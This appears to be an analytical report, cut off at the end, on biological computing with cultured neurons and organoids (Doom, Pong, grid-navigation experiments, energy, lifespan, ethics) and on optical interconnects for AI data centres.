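In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores a three-dimensional maze and shoots enemies. Futurism's *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom* reports that Sean Cole, an independent developer, set up the training in less than a week through the company's cloud service. The cells played clumsily and their character died often, and Kagan compared them to a beginner who had never seen a computer.

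The conventional software in this system learns as well. According to DOOM Neuron, the project's documentation, a neural network called the encoder turns information about the player's health and position, the walls and the enemies into pulses, and a decoder turns the cells' resulting spikes into moves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusts both to raise the score. The cells receive extra pulses after good and bad events, so the encoder, the decoder and the cells can all improve at the same time.

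Suppose the cells learned nothing and just fired more in whichever region the encoder stimulated. The encoder could learn to stimulate one region whenever an enemy appeared, and the decoder could learn to shoot whenever that region fired. The system would get better at Doom with the cells acting only as an unreliable wire. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Cole's warning about a related danger, that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to choose the moves itself.

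As precautions, Cole kept the decoder simple, scoring each action with a weighted sum of spike counts, and provided tests that replace the spikes with zeros or random numbers. He reports that the system learned nothing in either test. These results suggest that the decoder doesn't ignore the cells, but they don't show that the cells learn, because a system that used the cells only to carry signals from the encoder to the decoder would fail the same tests. If every spike count is zero, for example, every action gets the same score, whatever the encoder has learned.

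Buntz ran the code without any neurons. In 451 attempts on an H100 chip, the system passed a modest score threshold 27% of the time with its normal signal, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. It never killed an enemy. Buntz takes the difference as a sign that the software was not simply playing by itself. But the normal signal in these runs also came from software, so a similar difference with real cells would be poor evidence that the cells had learned.

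The more relevant claim in the documentation is that the score kept improving after Cole froze the encoder, but no figures are given, and the decoder could still have been learning unless he froze that too. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone, again without figures. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* repeats the company's claim that its system reached its level faster than silicon systems. The cells may have contributed some learning, but the available results don't rule out that the software did all of it. A convincing test would freeze both the encoder and decoder, and compare living cells that receive feedback with living cells that do not.

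### Do neurons learn from fewer trials?

Cortical Labs' main claim about its neurons concerns sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per trial. It does not claim that they play better than the best software. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) tested sample efficiency in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* by comparing the Pong cultures with three well-known reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN, A2C and PPO.

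A culture played an average of 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70. They repeated the training from 150 random starting points and tried three kinds of input. With every kind of input, the cultures had the longest average rallies and were the only players whose rallies lengthened significantly over the session. With tens of thousands of rallies, all three algorithms overtook the cultures.

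Matching the number of rallies is reasonable, and the researchers checked that different batch sizes and learning rates made little difference. The inputs, however, seem to have put the algorithms at a serious disadvantage:

- In one version, the algorithm received only the change in the ball's and paddle's coordinates since the last frame. It could tell which way the ball was moving, but not where the ball or the paddle was.
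- In another, it received the ball's position but not the paddle's. The cultures' signals, by contrast, were adjusted to reflect the ball's position relative to the paddle.
- In the third, it received the difference between two images of 40 by 40 pixels, and had to work out from 70 rallies which pixels mattered.

None of the versions directly supplied the most useful number, the ball's height relative to the paddle. A program given that number only needs to learn to move towards the ball, which it could do by finding out whether a single weight should be positive or negative. That should take far fewer than 70 rallies. The comparison shows that general-purpose deep learning algorithms learn slowly from awkward inputs, which researchers already knew, but not that neurons learn faster than a suitable program.

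The results also varied with the measure. With the ball-position input, A2C produced a higher share of long rallies than the human cultures in the last fifteen minutes, though a rally counted as long at only three hits. The researchers also tested an active inference program, which was based on the same theory as the cultures' feedback and learned faster than the three algorithms. Better software on an ordinary chip may therefore provide some of the apparent advantage of neurons.

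### A fairer comparison

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful experiment by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute. An agent on a 6-by-6 grid had to find food by following a smell. At each step, a group of electrodes in the centre of the array stimulated the cells at one of three pulse rates, indicating whether the food was to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The program then counted spikes in three surrounding regions and turned the agent left, moved it forward or turned it right, depending on which region was most active compared with its usual level.

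Neither the encoding nor the decoding changed during a trial, so any learning had to happen in the cells. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings across 26 cultures and over 4,000 hours of play. They shortlisted 64, retested them on other cultures and found 12 that worked consistently. In the main test, the cells played five episodes of 30 steps, with two minutes' rest between episodes. The table shows how often the action matched the signal, compared with 33% by chance.

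| Trials | Episode 1 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the three output regions shuffled | 32% | 29% |
| No cells | 7% | 9% |

These numbers are the best evidence so far that cultured neurons can learn a task without help from adaptive software, but selecting the best trials makes them look stronger than they are. The researchers ran 256 trials on the shortlisted settings, so the best 1% is only two or three trials, though each ran on several cultures. A lucky final episode in one of them could account for much of the rise. Luck affects the best 10% less, and that group still rose by seven points. The control without cells scored far below chance, presumably because there were almost no spikes to count, so it is a less useful comparison than it looks.

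The cells also seem to have learned only part of the task. When the researchers swapped left and right in the recordings, about two-thirds of the improvement in the best trials remained. The cells had improved mostly at moving forward at the right moment and much less at choosing which way to turn.

With the best settings, the cells scored 1.18 times as much as DQN in a single episode of 150 steps and 1.25 times as much in the five shorter episodes. DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cells. This comparison is fairer than the one in Pong because DQN received the same simple information and the researchers tested about 9,500 configurations to find good ones for such short training.

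However, they let DQN learn from each step only once, to match the cells. DQN normally stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly, which is one of the main ways it makes use of limited data. The rule makes sense for comparing two learners under the same conditions, but less sense for deciding what to build, since an engineer with 150 steps of data would reuse them.

DQN is also a strange comparison for such a small problem. With three signals and three actions, an agent could choose its moves from a table of nine numbers. Zhou and colleagues left out table-based methods because such methods do not capture the complex dynamics of neural networks. But this comparison matters most, because a simple method that learned faster would undermine the claim that neurons are especially sample-efficient. The sample count also excludes the searches for the right settings, which took 4,000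 hours. Once those settings were found, the cells needed only 150 steps.

In the grid experiment, the cells did better with two-minute rests than in one continuous session, so some of the change probably survived the rests. The trials were also only two minutes apart, so effects from earlier trials may have carried over. Together with the pole experiment, this suggests that the learning lasts for minutes but less than an hour.

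### The gap between neurons and silicon

Silicon systems solved versions of all these tasks years ago. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program playing the Atari version of Pong scored 19.2 out of a possible 21 with only three active units in one of its layers. It needed 200 million training steps. At a common rate of fifteen steps a second, that is about five months of continuous play, or some 11,000 times as long as one session with the neurons. Silicon ends up far better at Pong, though this algorithm learned it extremely slowly. But a trained program keeps its skill indefinitely and anyone can copy it in seconds, while each new culture has to learn from scratch.

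The organoids' pole-balancing task is also a beginner's exercise for software. *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* reports a trained network that balanced the pole from a range of starting positions for the full 500 steps the simulator allows. Programs such as *Gunner* learn whole Doom scenarios by reinforcement learning, without any living cells.

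Playing these games is much further from AGI than the neurons are from the game-playing programs. Current AI models write operating systems and prove theorems, while the best evidence of unaided learning in a dish is a rise from about 39% to 53% on a choice between three actions. The neurons also receive very little information. In the grid experiment, the best settings took six to twelve seconds per step, including feedback, and each step delivered one of three signals, which is at most about a quarter of a bit per second. A compressed page of English contains roughly 3,000 bits, so sending one to the cells at that rate would take at least three hours.

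More electrodes and faster signals would help, and there is some evidence that the cells could use them. In early versions of the Pong experiment, cultures played better when researchers gave them more detailed information about the ball. But Zhou and colleagues found that most pulse settings produced no consistent learning, and nobody can yet calculate in advance which ones will work. Replacing silicon with neurons therefore has not removed the software problem, because researchers still have to work out how to teach the cells.

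## Neural tissue and organic materials as computer parts

Even if researchers learn to teach cultured neurons reliably, the cells will work as computer parts only if someone can grow them, keep them alive, connect them to electronics and replace them when they die, all for less than the price of another chip.

### The organoid intelligence programme

Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) proposed the most ambitious plan for doing this in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*. They wanted to build computers around brain organoids because they expected living tissue to need far less energy than silicon. They also expected it to keep learning while it works, whereas developers usually fix an AI model's weights when training ends. They hoped to exploit the dense wiring of brain tissue too, since an organoid packs its cells about as closely as a brain does.

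The researchers' organoids at the time were under half a millimetre wide and contained fewer than 100,000 cells. The researchers planned to grow each organoid to about 10 million cells, feed it through tiny channels, wrap it in flexible electrodes and eventually connect it to others.

The energy argument compares the brain with Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2022, which did about 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that the brain runs at about the same speed on 20 watts, which makes it a million times as efficient. But Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, which would make it only about 1,000 times as efficient as Frontier. Chips have also improved since 2022. At Carlsmith's figure, the brain would do only about six times as much arithmetic per joule as Nvidia's B200, though the chip's figure is for less precise 4-bit numbers.

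Smirnova and colleagues then multiply the energy advantage by an advantage in data. People can learn a simple visual task from about ten examples, while machines had failed to learn it from ten million. They calculate that a machine needs 10^10 times as much energy as a person to learn something new, assuming both spend the same amount of time on each example.

Their example shows how much that assumption matters. They estimate that training AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, took about 4 × 10^10 joules, roughly what an adult's whole body uses in ten years. The brain alone uses about 6 × 10^9 joules in that time. If a person needs ten years to become a strong player, the brain uses about a sixth of the energy that AlphaGo's training did. AlphaGo needed far more games than a person does, but it played each one much faster.

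They also warn that a working system would not use energy as a human body does, because cell-culture equipment needs much more power than the small organoids it supports. This is already true of the machines now on sale.

### CL1 units in Melbourne and Singapore

Cortical Labs builds the life support, recording equipment and application software into each CL1, so the machine needs no outside computer. Customers can buy one or use the company's units in Melbourne over the internet.

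In March 2026 Cortical Labs announced two small data centres. The Melbourne site would have 120 units and the Singapore site would grow in phases to as many as 1,000, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*. The Singapore project has begun with a rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore. The university's medical school presented the rack on 6 August with Cortical Labs and the data-centre operator DayOne, and calls it the first independently operated rack of its kind (NUS Medicine, 2026).

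In its announcement, NUS Medicine promises AI capacity with "significantly lower power intensity" but gives no figures for energy, speed or accuracy. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) notes that nobody has published a benchmark that would allow a comparison with ordinary servers. The rack therefore shows that a university can install and run these machines, but not that they do any useful computing.

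They may be worth having for other reasons. Rickie Patani, who supervises the cell culture in Singapore, expects the rack to speed up drug discovery and research on neurological disease. Researchers can use a dish of human neurons to test how a drug affects them, even if the dish is a very poor computer. Hon Weng Chong, Cortical Labs' founder, does intend the neurons for computing, but as a supplement to AI where data is scarce, for example in fraud detection or robotics.

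### Energy per neuron

Cortical Labs says a CL1 uses about 25 watts (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*). IO+ gives 800,000 neurons per unit, while TechSpot cites more recent reports of about 200,000. At either count, a CL1 uses far more power per neuron than a brain does.

| System | Power | Neurons | Power per neuron (brain = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | 86 billion | 1 |
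| CL1, higher count | 25 W | 800,000 | 134,000 |
| CL1, lower count | 25 W | 200,000 | 540,000 |
| Imagined CL1 with shared life support | 1 W | 800,000 | 5,400 |

The cells use almost none of this power. At the brain's rate, 800,000 neurons would need less than 0.2 milliwatts, under a thousandth of one per cent of the total. Nearly all the rest must go to the electronics and to life support, which, according to Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, filters waste, controls the temperature, mixes gases and pumps fluid round the cells. Chong has said that each unit uses less power than a handheld calculator, according to NDTV's *Startup Builds Data Centres Powered By Human Brain Cells, Not Chips*, but this could only be true of the cells, since the whole machine uses 25 watts.

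One large incubator could serve many cultures, which should greatly reduce the power used per culture. The present racks do not seem to share incubators this way. ChannelLife reports that a rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, which is 28 to 33 watts per unit, slightly more than a unit draws on its own.

Sharing also has a limit, because every culture needs its own circuits to stimulate and record the cells. Even if those circuits used one watt per culture and everything else used no power, the system would still use about 5,400 times as much power per neuron as a brain. To match the brain's power use per neuron, the machine would have to support more than 100 billion neurons on its present 25 watts.

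Power per neuron is an imperfect measure because buyers care about how much computation they get. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and each cultured neuron does as much as one in a brain, the CL1's 800,000 neurons do about 9 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 graphics card does about 500 times more per watt. If a brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the card is about five times as efficient as the CL1, and at Smirnova's figure of 10^18, the CL1 is about twice as efficient as the card. All three comparisons make the very generous assumption that a loosely organised layer of cells computes as well, neuron for neuron, as a brain.

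*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* allows a more direct comparison. Researchers in Dresden used a CL1 to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in images shrunk to 16 pixels. A session of 1,000 images took about three hours. At 25 watts, that is 270 joules per image, not counting the three hours of rest that followed. An RTX 4090 running ResNet-152 at a tenth of its rated speed would need about half a joule to classify a photograph. The CL1 used roughly 500 times as much energy as the GPU would need, on a far easier task. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers designed the sessions to study learning and spent much of the time giving the cells feedback.

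### Lifespan and oxygen

Cortical Labs claims that a CL1 keeps its neurons alive for up to six months. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out remote access to organoids on electrodes. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, report that these organoids can last more than 100 days. The same kind of organoid can survive for years in a gently shaken dish, and neurons in a person last for decades. The limit therefore seems to come from the conditions on the chip rather than the cells, so engineers may be able to extend it.

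For now, a data centre with 1,000 units would have to replace about 2,000 cultures a year, or five or six a day. It would also need to start growing replacements well in advance. FinalSpark, for example, grows its organoids for 12 weeks before moving them onto electrodes.

Organoids also have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surface, and the cells along the way consume them. According to *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* (Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues, 2026), only cells within about 200 to 400 micrometres of the surface get enough. By day 60, more than half of the cells between 150 and 600 micrometres down are short of oxygen or dead.

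This makes it hard to build anything brain-sized. If oxygen reaches 300 micrometres into tissue, it supplies about 94% of a ball one millimetre across, 39% of a ball four millimetres across, and just over 1% of a ball the size of a human brain. Real organoids do a little better than these figures suggest, because their most active neurons tend to settle near the surface. But Qian (2026), in *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids*, considers lack of oxygen the main reason researchers cannot grow organoids that resemble a fetal brain beyond the late second trimester.

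Shaking the dish brings fresh fluid to the organoid's surface but not to its interior. Many laboratories instead cut organoids into slices 200 to 500 micrometres thick and rest them on a porous membrane, with air above and nutrients below. This works well, and researchers have recorded from such slices for more than six months. However, slicing loses much of the three-dimensional structure that was one of the main reasons for using organoids.

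A better solution would be artificial blood vessels. Engineers can already pump fluid through small channels beside the tissue, and *Cerebral Organoids with Integrated Endothelial Networks Emulate the Neurovascular Unit* describes growing organoids with the cells that line blood vessels, which reduced cell death in the core. These networks are still much simpler than a brain's blood supply. They would also have to work from early in an organoid's growth, because in one experiment that Vijakumaran and colleagues review, restoring oxygen to a starved organoid restarted cell division but not the supply of mature neurons.

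### Getting signals in and out

The CL1 has few electrodes for its number of neurons, and FinalSpark has only eight for each organoid. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes chips with denser arrays of tens of thousands of electrodes, made with the same processes as ordinary computer chips. But these chips are still flat, which makes them a poor fit for organoids.

Probes inserted into the tissue reach further. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that a Neuropixels probe, a set of silicon needles that neuroscientists use in mice, would put about 500 electrodes into an organoid one millimetre wide and record from 384 of them at a time. It would displace about 1.5% of the tissue and come within range of about 14% of the cells, but it would pick up only a small fraction of those cells because most neurons are silent most of the time.

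Some interfaces work with few channels. Cochlear implants restore useful hearing with 10 to 22 electrodes, as Smirnova and colleagues note. But a person with an implant has a whole brain to interpret the signal and other ways to learn about the world, while an organoid gets all its information through its electrodes.

More recordings also require more conventional computing. Smirnova and colleagues expect their electrode shells to produce so much data that the programme will need supercomputers, and they suggest discarding most of the data immediately, as physicists do at the Large Hadron Collider. A machine will have trouble saving energy overall if interpreting its output takes a supercomputer.

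### Variation, speed and copying

Unlike two chips of the same model, two cultures don't run the same program in the same way. Cells settle in different places and form different connections, and the method used to grow them affects how they behave. Each culture also changes with time. In the Dresden experiment, accuracy reached 95.6% at best, with electrodes the researchers had carefully chosen for moderate, stable activity. With electrodes whose signals drifted, accuracy was 83.3%, lower than before the cells received any feedback. These results all came from one culture, so nobody knows how well the same settings would work in another. In later sessions, most of the activity had moved into one small area of the chip, and accuracy fell despite further adjustments.

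The culture also struggled with a slightly harder task. When the number of symbols rose from two to four, its accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Neurons are slow as well. They usually fire 1 to 10 times a second, and up to about 300 times under stimulation, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. A brain compensates by running billions of neurons at once, which a small culture cannot do. Slowness is an even bigger problem for training, because software can train on thousands of simulated games at high speed and in parallel, while a culture can train only in real time. At the Dresden rate, with rests, showing a culture all 60,000 training images in the standard collection of handwritten digits once would take 15 days, about a twelfth of its life.

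The most serious obstacle to building AGI this way is that nobody can copy what a neural culture has learned. Jordan and colleagues contrast this with an artificial network, where a programmer knows the formula that turns inputs into outputs and can set every weight, so copying the weights copies the skill. In living tissue, the formula is unknown and keeps changing, and nobody can set the connections individually.

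A developer can spend a billion dollars training one model because the cost is spread over millions of copies, but each culture has to be trained separately. If a culture needed a month of training and died after six months, it would spend a sixth of its life learning, and the owner of 1,000 units would have to pay for about 2,000 trainings a year. The cost would be small for a skill that cells pick up in minutes, but in the experiments so far such skills also disappeared within an hour.

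General intelligence would presumably take much longer to learn. Spichak (2026) reports in *Biocomputing* that Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University, a leader of the organoid programme, thinks a biological system that learns might need several years of training. That is many times longer than current cultures live. Fred Jordan, co-founder of FinalSpark, also considers training the biggest challenge, but he is more optimistic and expects that in ten years biocomputers will be much more useful than quantum computers are today. Hartung sees more promise in using what researchers learn from tissue to design better electronic chips.

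### Using light in place of electrodes

Optogenetics might remove much of the bottleneck at the electrodes. Researchers give the neurons a gene for an opsin, a protein that responds to light. A flash then makes a chosen cell fire without disturbing its neighbours the way an electrode would. To read the activity, they add a dye or another protein that changes brightness when a cell is active, and watch the tissue through a microscope. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists high precision as the method's main attraction, but lists only electrical stimulation for the CL1.

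Smirnova and colleagues propose an all-optical system that would stimulate individual cells in an organoid and record activity throughout it. Existing microscopes can image a volume a few hundred micrometres wide about a thousand times a second, and can tell the cells apart as long as few are active at once. Stimulating cells is considerably slower than recording from them. The researchers see optical methods as a way to find out what organoids can compute, and do not expect them to be the final technology.

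Energy use is one reason for doubt. FinalSpark uses ultraviolet light for a different purpose, to release chemicals such as dopamine near its organoids. Its lamp emits 260 milliwatts, about 1,400 times what the neurons in a CL1 would need if they used energy at the brain's rate. An optogenetic system could use a weaker, better-aimed beam, but it would also need a microscope and a computer to process the images.

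Light might in principle also help copy a culture. A synapse often strengthens when the cell before it fires just ahead of the cell after it, so a precise enough beam could adjust chosen connections by making pairs of cells fire in order. But 800,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each have 800 million connections. Adjusting 1,000 a second would take more than nine days, and the first connections might well change again before the last were adjusted. The operator would also need to know how strong each connection was in the original culture, which a recording of its activity does not directly show.

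### Organic electronics without living cells

Some nonliving organic materials can imitate a synapse. The usual device is a transistor made from a plastic-like polymer that conducts electricity. A small voltage pushes ions (charged atoms or molecules) into the polymer or pulls them out, which changes how easily current flows through it. If the ions stay put when the voltage stops, the device keeps its new setting, much as a synapse keeps its weight. If they drift back within a second or so, the device imitates the short-lived changes in real synapses.

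A grid of these devices can do a neural network's arithmetic. Each input is a voltage, and each device passes a current equal to that voltage multiplied by the device's conductance, which represents a weight. The currents add up where they meet on a shared wire. The grid does this arithmetic where it stores the weights, which would ease the memory wall.

Moving ions takes longer than moving electrons, so early polymer devices were slow. They have since improved a great deal. In 2017 Yoeri van de Burgt and colleagues made one with more than 500 distinct settings, and in 2020 Armantas Melianas and colleagues reported polymer devices that switched in 20 nanoseconds and survived more than a billion write-and-read cycles at 90°C. That is fast and durable enough for many uses, but keeping a setting accurate for months is harder, because ions leak and many polymers react with water or oxygen. Schottlender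 and colleagues think that electronic synapses in general, most of which use other materials, are promising but not yet reliable enough for larger systems.

These devices are more practical than living tissue because they need no feeding, and an engineer can measure their settings and write them into another grid. But they lack the abilities that draw people to neurons, such as learning from few examples, unless someone supplies a learning method that has them. They compete with other kinds of computer memory, and if they succeed, they will run the same sort of software more cheaply.

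Polymers may be more useful in the near future for connecting electronics to tissue. A coating of PEDOT:PSS, a common conducting polymer, lets an electrode record from and stimulate cells more effectively. *NeuroSuite for Long‐Term Functional and Structural Studies of Air‐Liquid Interface Cerebral Organoids* describes a soft, perforated electrode sheet that lets oxygen and nutrients through. The sheet bends with the tissue as the tissue grows, and it recorded from organoid slices up to five millimetres wide for more than six months.

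### The moral status of larger organoids

If engineers solve these problems, they may create tissue that it would be wrong to use, though people disagree about how close that is. Hartung told Spichak that experiments are still very far from producing anything ethically relevant, but an ethicist attends all his laboratory's meetings so the team can discuss problems before they arise. He seems to be right about present systems. At 12 weeks, a fetus's developing cortex has about three billion cells, at least 30,000 times as many as the organoids in his programme had in 2023. The Singapore rack contains about 16 million neurons by the higher count, which IO+ compares to a frog's brain, but they are divided among 20 separate dishes.

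The programme aims for a single organoid of 10 million cells, which would come closer to the frog's neuron count in one connected piece, though not all of its cells would be neurons. Smirnova and colleagues, including Hartung, accept that worries about pain and consciousness will grow as organoids become more complex, receive information and form memories. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Smirnova's group also discusses what the bioethics literature calls the Greely dilemma. People build models of the human brain partly because experiments on living human brains would be wrong, but the better the model becomes, the more the same objection applies to it.

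Others may object whether or not the tissue can feel anything. Smirnova and colleagues expect some people to see making human-like entities in a laboratory as an insult to human dignity, for religious or secular reasons. Using mouse neurons, which also learned to play Pong, might answer that objection, but a large mouse organoid could presumably suffer if a human one could. Cortical Labs presents the CL1 as an "ethically superior alternative to animal testing", and replacing animals with a thin layer of cells does seem to be an improvement.

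An organoid that learned continually, remembered for years and pursued goals would be a much better computer part than anything available today, but also a much stronger candidate for moral concern. Its owners would train it with signals that researchers already call rewards and punishments, and throw it away when it wore out. A company could therefore spend many years growing larger tissue and then find that regulators, or its own ethicists, would not let it use the result.

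## Moving data with light

Optical links are a much less speculative hardware change than living tissue. They replace only the copper wiring that carries data between chips, leaving the models and arithmetic unchanged. Data centres have long used light to send data between racks. Engineers are now bringing optical links closer to the chips, which could save energy and let many more chips work together as one machine.

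### Why chips need fast links

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide it among many. Each chip does its share of a layer's arithmetic, and the chips often have to exchange results before any of them can start the next layer. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic because each token has to reach the chips that hold the parts of the model that will process it. If the links between chips are slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle.

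The busiest network joins the chips in a rack, or a small group of racks, so that they act as one machine. It accounts for more than 80% of a data centre's bandwidth during training, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026). Carson's *Charting the Photonic Future of AI Interconnect* describes a rack of 72 chips, each linked to the others at 7.2 terabits per second. That is about a ninth of the rate at which a B200 chip reads its own memory.

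Each copper lane in such a rack carries 200 gigabits per second. At that speed, the current flows mostly near the surface of the wire, which raises its resistance, and the insulation absorbs some of the signal. Both losses grow with speed and length, so an ordinary copper cable reaches only about one metre. Powered cables can reach three metres, but they use more energy.

Engineers measure signal loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels of loss cuts a signal's power to a tenth. According to Nvidia figures in the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia outlines plans for using light for communication between AI GPUs*, a 200-gigabit signal can lose about 22 decibels between a switch chip and the optical module at the edge of the box. At that loss, only about 0.6% of the power arrives, and extra circuits have to use energy to correct the damage. Glass fibre loses less than 0.3 decibels per kilometre,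 so more than 93% of the light is left after a kilometre.

Light in glass carries more data further than electrical signals in copper cable, although the two travel at similar speeds. This matters because the groups of chips are growing. Huawei already joins 384 chips in one group, and Huawei and Google each plan groups of more than 9,000, far too many to fit within a metre of one another.

### From laser to detector

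In an optical link, a laser usually supplies a steady beam, and a modulator varies the beam's brightness to represent the data. One common type of modulator is a microring, a ring-shaped channel beside a straight one. The ring draws off light of one wavelength, and a small voltage changes which wavelength it draws off, so the circuit can let the beam pass or block it.

On a chip, the light travels through a waveguide, a narrow strip of transparent material such as silicon or glass. Between chips it travels through fibre. At the far end, a detector turns the light back into a current, and an amplifier makes the current strong enough for ordinary circuits to read.

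Several colours can share a fibre without interfering. Converge Digest reports that Lightmatter, an American photonics company, sent 800 gigabits per second through one fibre on 16 wavelengths. Some designs need no modulator because they vary the laser's current. Kohli and Teissier argue for one such design, which uses small lasers called VCSELs.

Most of the energy goes into the electronics at each end. A processor produces hundreds of fairly slow signals, and circuits have to combine them into a few fast ones, correct distortions, drive the modulator and then reverse the process. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) points out that switching from copper to light does not remove the energy and bandwidth limits inside these circuits.

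### Bringing the optics closer

The main way to save energy is to shorten the copper between the chip and the optics. Tom's Hardware's *Inside optical and the battle for scale* describes four stages. Pluggable modules, the present standard, sit about 45 centimetres from the switch chip. Near-package optics cut the distance to about 15 centimetres. Co-packaged optics sit inside the same package as the chip. In the most ambitious designs, the optics are part of the interposer, a slab beneath the chip that connects it to its neighbours.

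The table compares Lightmatter's energy-per-bit figures for each stage with Kohli and Teissier's. The last column shows the power needed to move 114 terabits per second, which is close to the full capacity of one Nvidia Quantum-X switch.

| Link | Lightmatter (pJ/bit) | Kohli and Teissier (pJ/bit) | Power at 114 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, up to about 1 m | not given | 5 | 570 W |
| Pluggable optics | 17–20 | 13.5 | 1,540–2,280 W |
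| Near-package optics | 8–15 | not given | 910–1,710 W |
| Co-packaged optics | 6–10 | about 8 | 680–1,140 W |
| Optics stacked under the chip | 3–5 | not given | 340–570 W |

Moving 114 × 10^12 bits per second takes about 1.9 kilowatts at 17 pJ/bit and about 340 watts at 3 pJ/bit. But both energy-per-bit figures come from Lightmatter, which sells the more efficient technology, and Converge Digest describes 3 pJ/bit as a demonstrated result in one place and a goal in another. By Kohli and Teissier's figures for existing products, switching from pluggable to co-packaged optics would save about 630 watts, or 40%.

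Their figures also show that copper uses less energy than today's co-packaged optics over distances of up to a metre. Replacing the copper inside a rack with optics would therefore increase energy use for now, so the reason to do it would be to connect more chips.

Laboratory measurements are much lower, but they usually cover only part of a link. *High-efficiency compact optical transmitter with a total bit energy of 0.78 pJ/bit* (2025) counts the modulator and its driver, but not a receiver. Kohli and Teissier cite a 2025 measurement of 0.9 pJ/bit for the optical parts of a VCSEL link, and expect about 2 pJ/bit for the complete link. They also cite a link made of tiny LEDs that used about 1 pJ/bit without fibre, while a similar Microsoft system with fibre used 3.6 pJ/bit.

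Nvidia's claims are harder to interpret. Nvidia says co-packaging cuts the power per port from 30 watts to 9. If a port carries 800 gigabits per second, as on the Quantum-X switch, 30 watts is 37.5 pJ/bit, about twice Lightmatter's figure for pluggable modules. If it carries 1.6 terabits per second, the energy falls from 19 pJ/bit to 5.6, which fits the other estimates much better.

Even large energy savings on links have a modest effect on a whole data centre. Polina Bayvel of University College London told Tom's Hardware that networking uses about 20% of the energy. Cutting that by 40% would allow about 9% more GPUs to run on the same supply, and a network that used no energy would allow 25% more. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 25% gain equals less than two months of growth.

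### Deployment in 2026

*Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the cloud company Lambda has linked more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec using co-packaged optics. The companies call it the first large-scale deployment to run production AI work. According to ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X*, delays fell by about 4% at the rack level and by up to 10% at the compute module level, while bandwidth stayed about the same as with pluggable modules. So far, the benefits are mostly lower power use and fewer faults.

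Nvidia began shipping a larger switch, Spectrum-X, to selected partners in June. It handles up to 400 terabits per second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*. It was in full production by August, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics enters full production* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the early adopters. Broadcom is shipping small numbers of its 51.2-terabit Bailly switch, which Meta has tested. 聯合新聞網's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects large volumes only in 2027 and 2028.

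All these switches connect racks to one another, while the links inside Nvidia's current racks are still copper. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that Nvidia plans to raise the bandwidth within a rack from about 130 terabytes per second to more than 1,000 with its Feynman generation, due in 2028. The plan includes co-packaged optics. In October the company showed a prototype with the optics on the interposer, which Rojas (2026), in *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*, says is for systems after 2028. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer* describes a related demonstration, still at the research stage, that sent 256 gigabits per second through one fibre on eight wavelengths.

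Customers may not want to give up modules they can unplug. In October, NVIDIA and Cisco announced a new pluggable format that is about 1.3 times as power-efficient as current modules, and Cisco emphasised that such modules are easy to service. Bayvel expects both pluggable modules and co-packaged optics to survive, with co-packaged optics taking perhaps 60% of the market.

### The Peking University system

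An experiment in China seemed to show a far larger gain. In *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, Zhang (2026) reported in July that researchers at Peking University had made AI inference more than 100 times faster using a ninth of the computing resources.

In *On-chip large-scale all-optical interconnect for ultra-low-latency deep neural network inference*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected five FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) through an optical switch. Each FPGA sent 400 gigabits per second on four colours of light. The switch has 16 inputs and 16 outputs, and steers the light by heating parts of its waveguides. Unlike an electronic switch, it does not convert the light to electricity or store data on the way. The loss was under 5 decibels on nearly every route, so about a third of the light got through. With standard error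 correction, all 20 routes the team tested carried data without errors.

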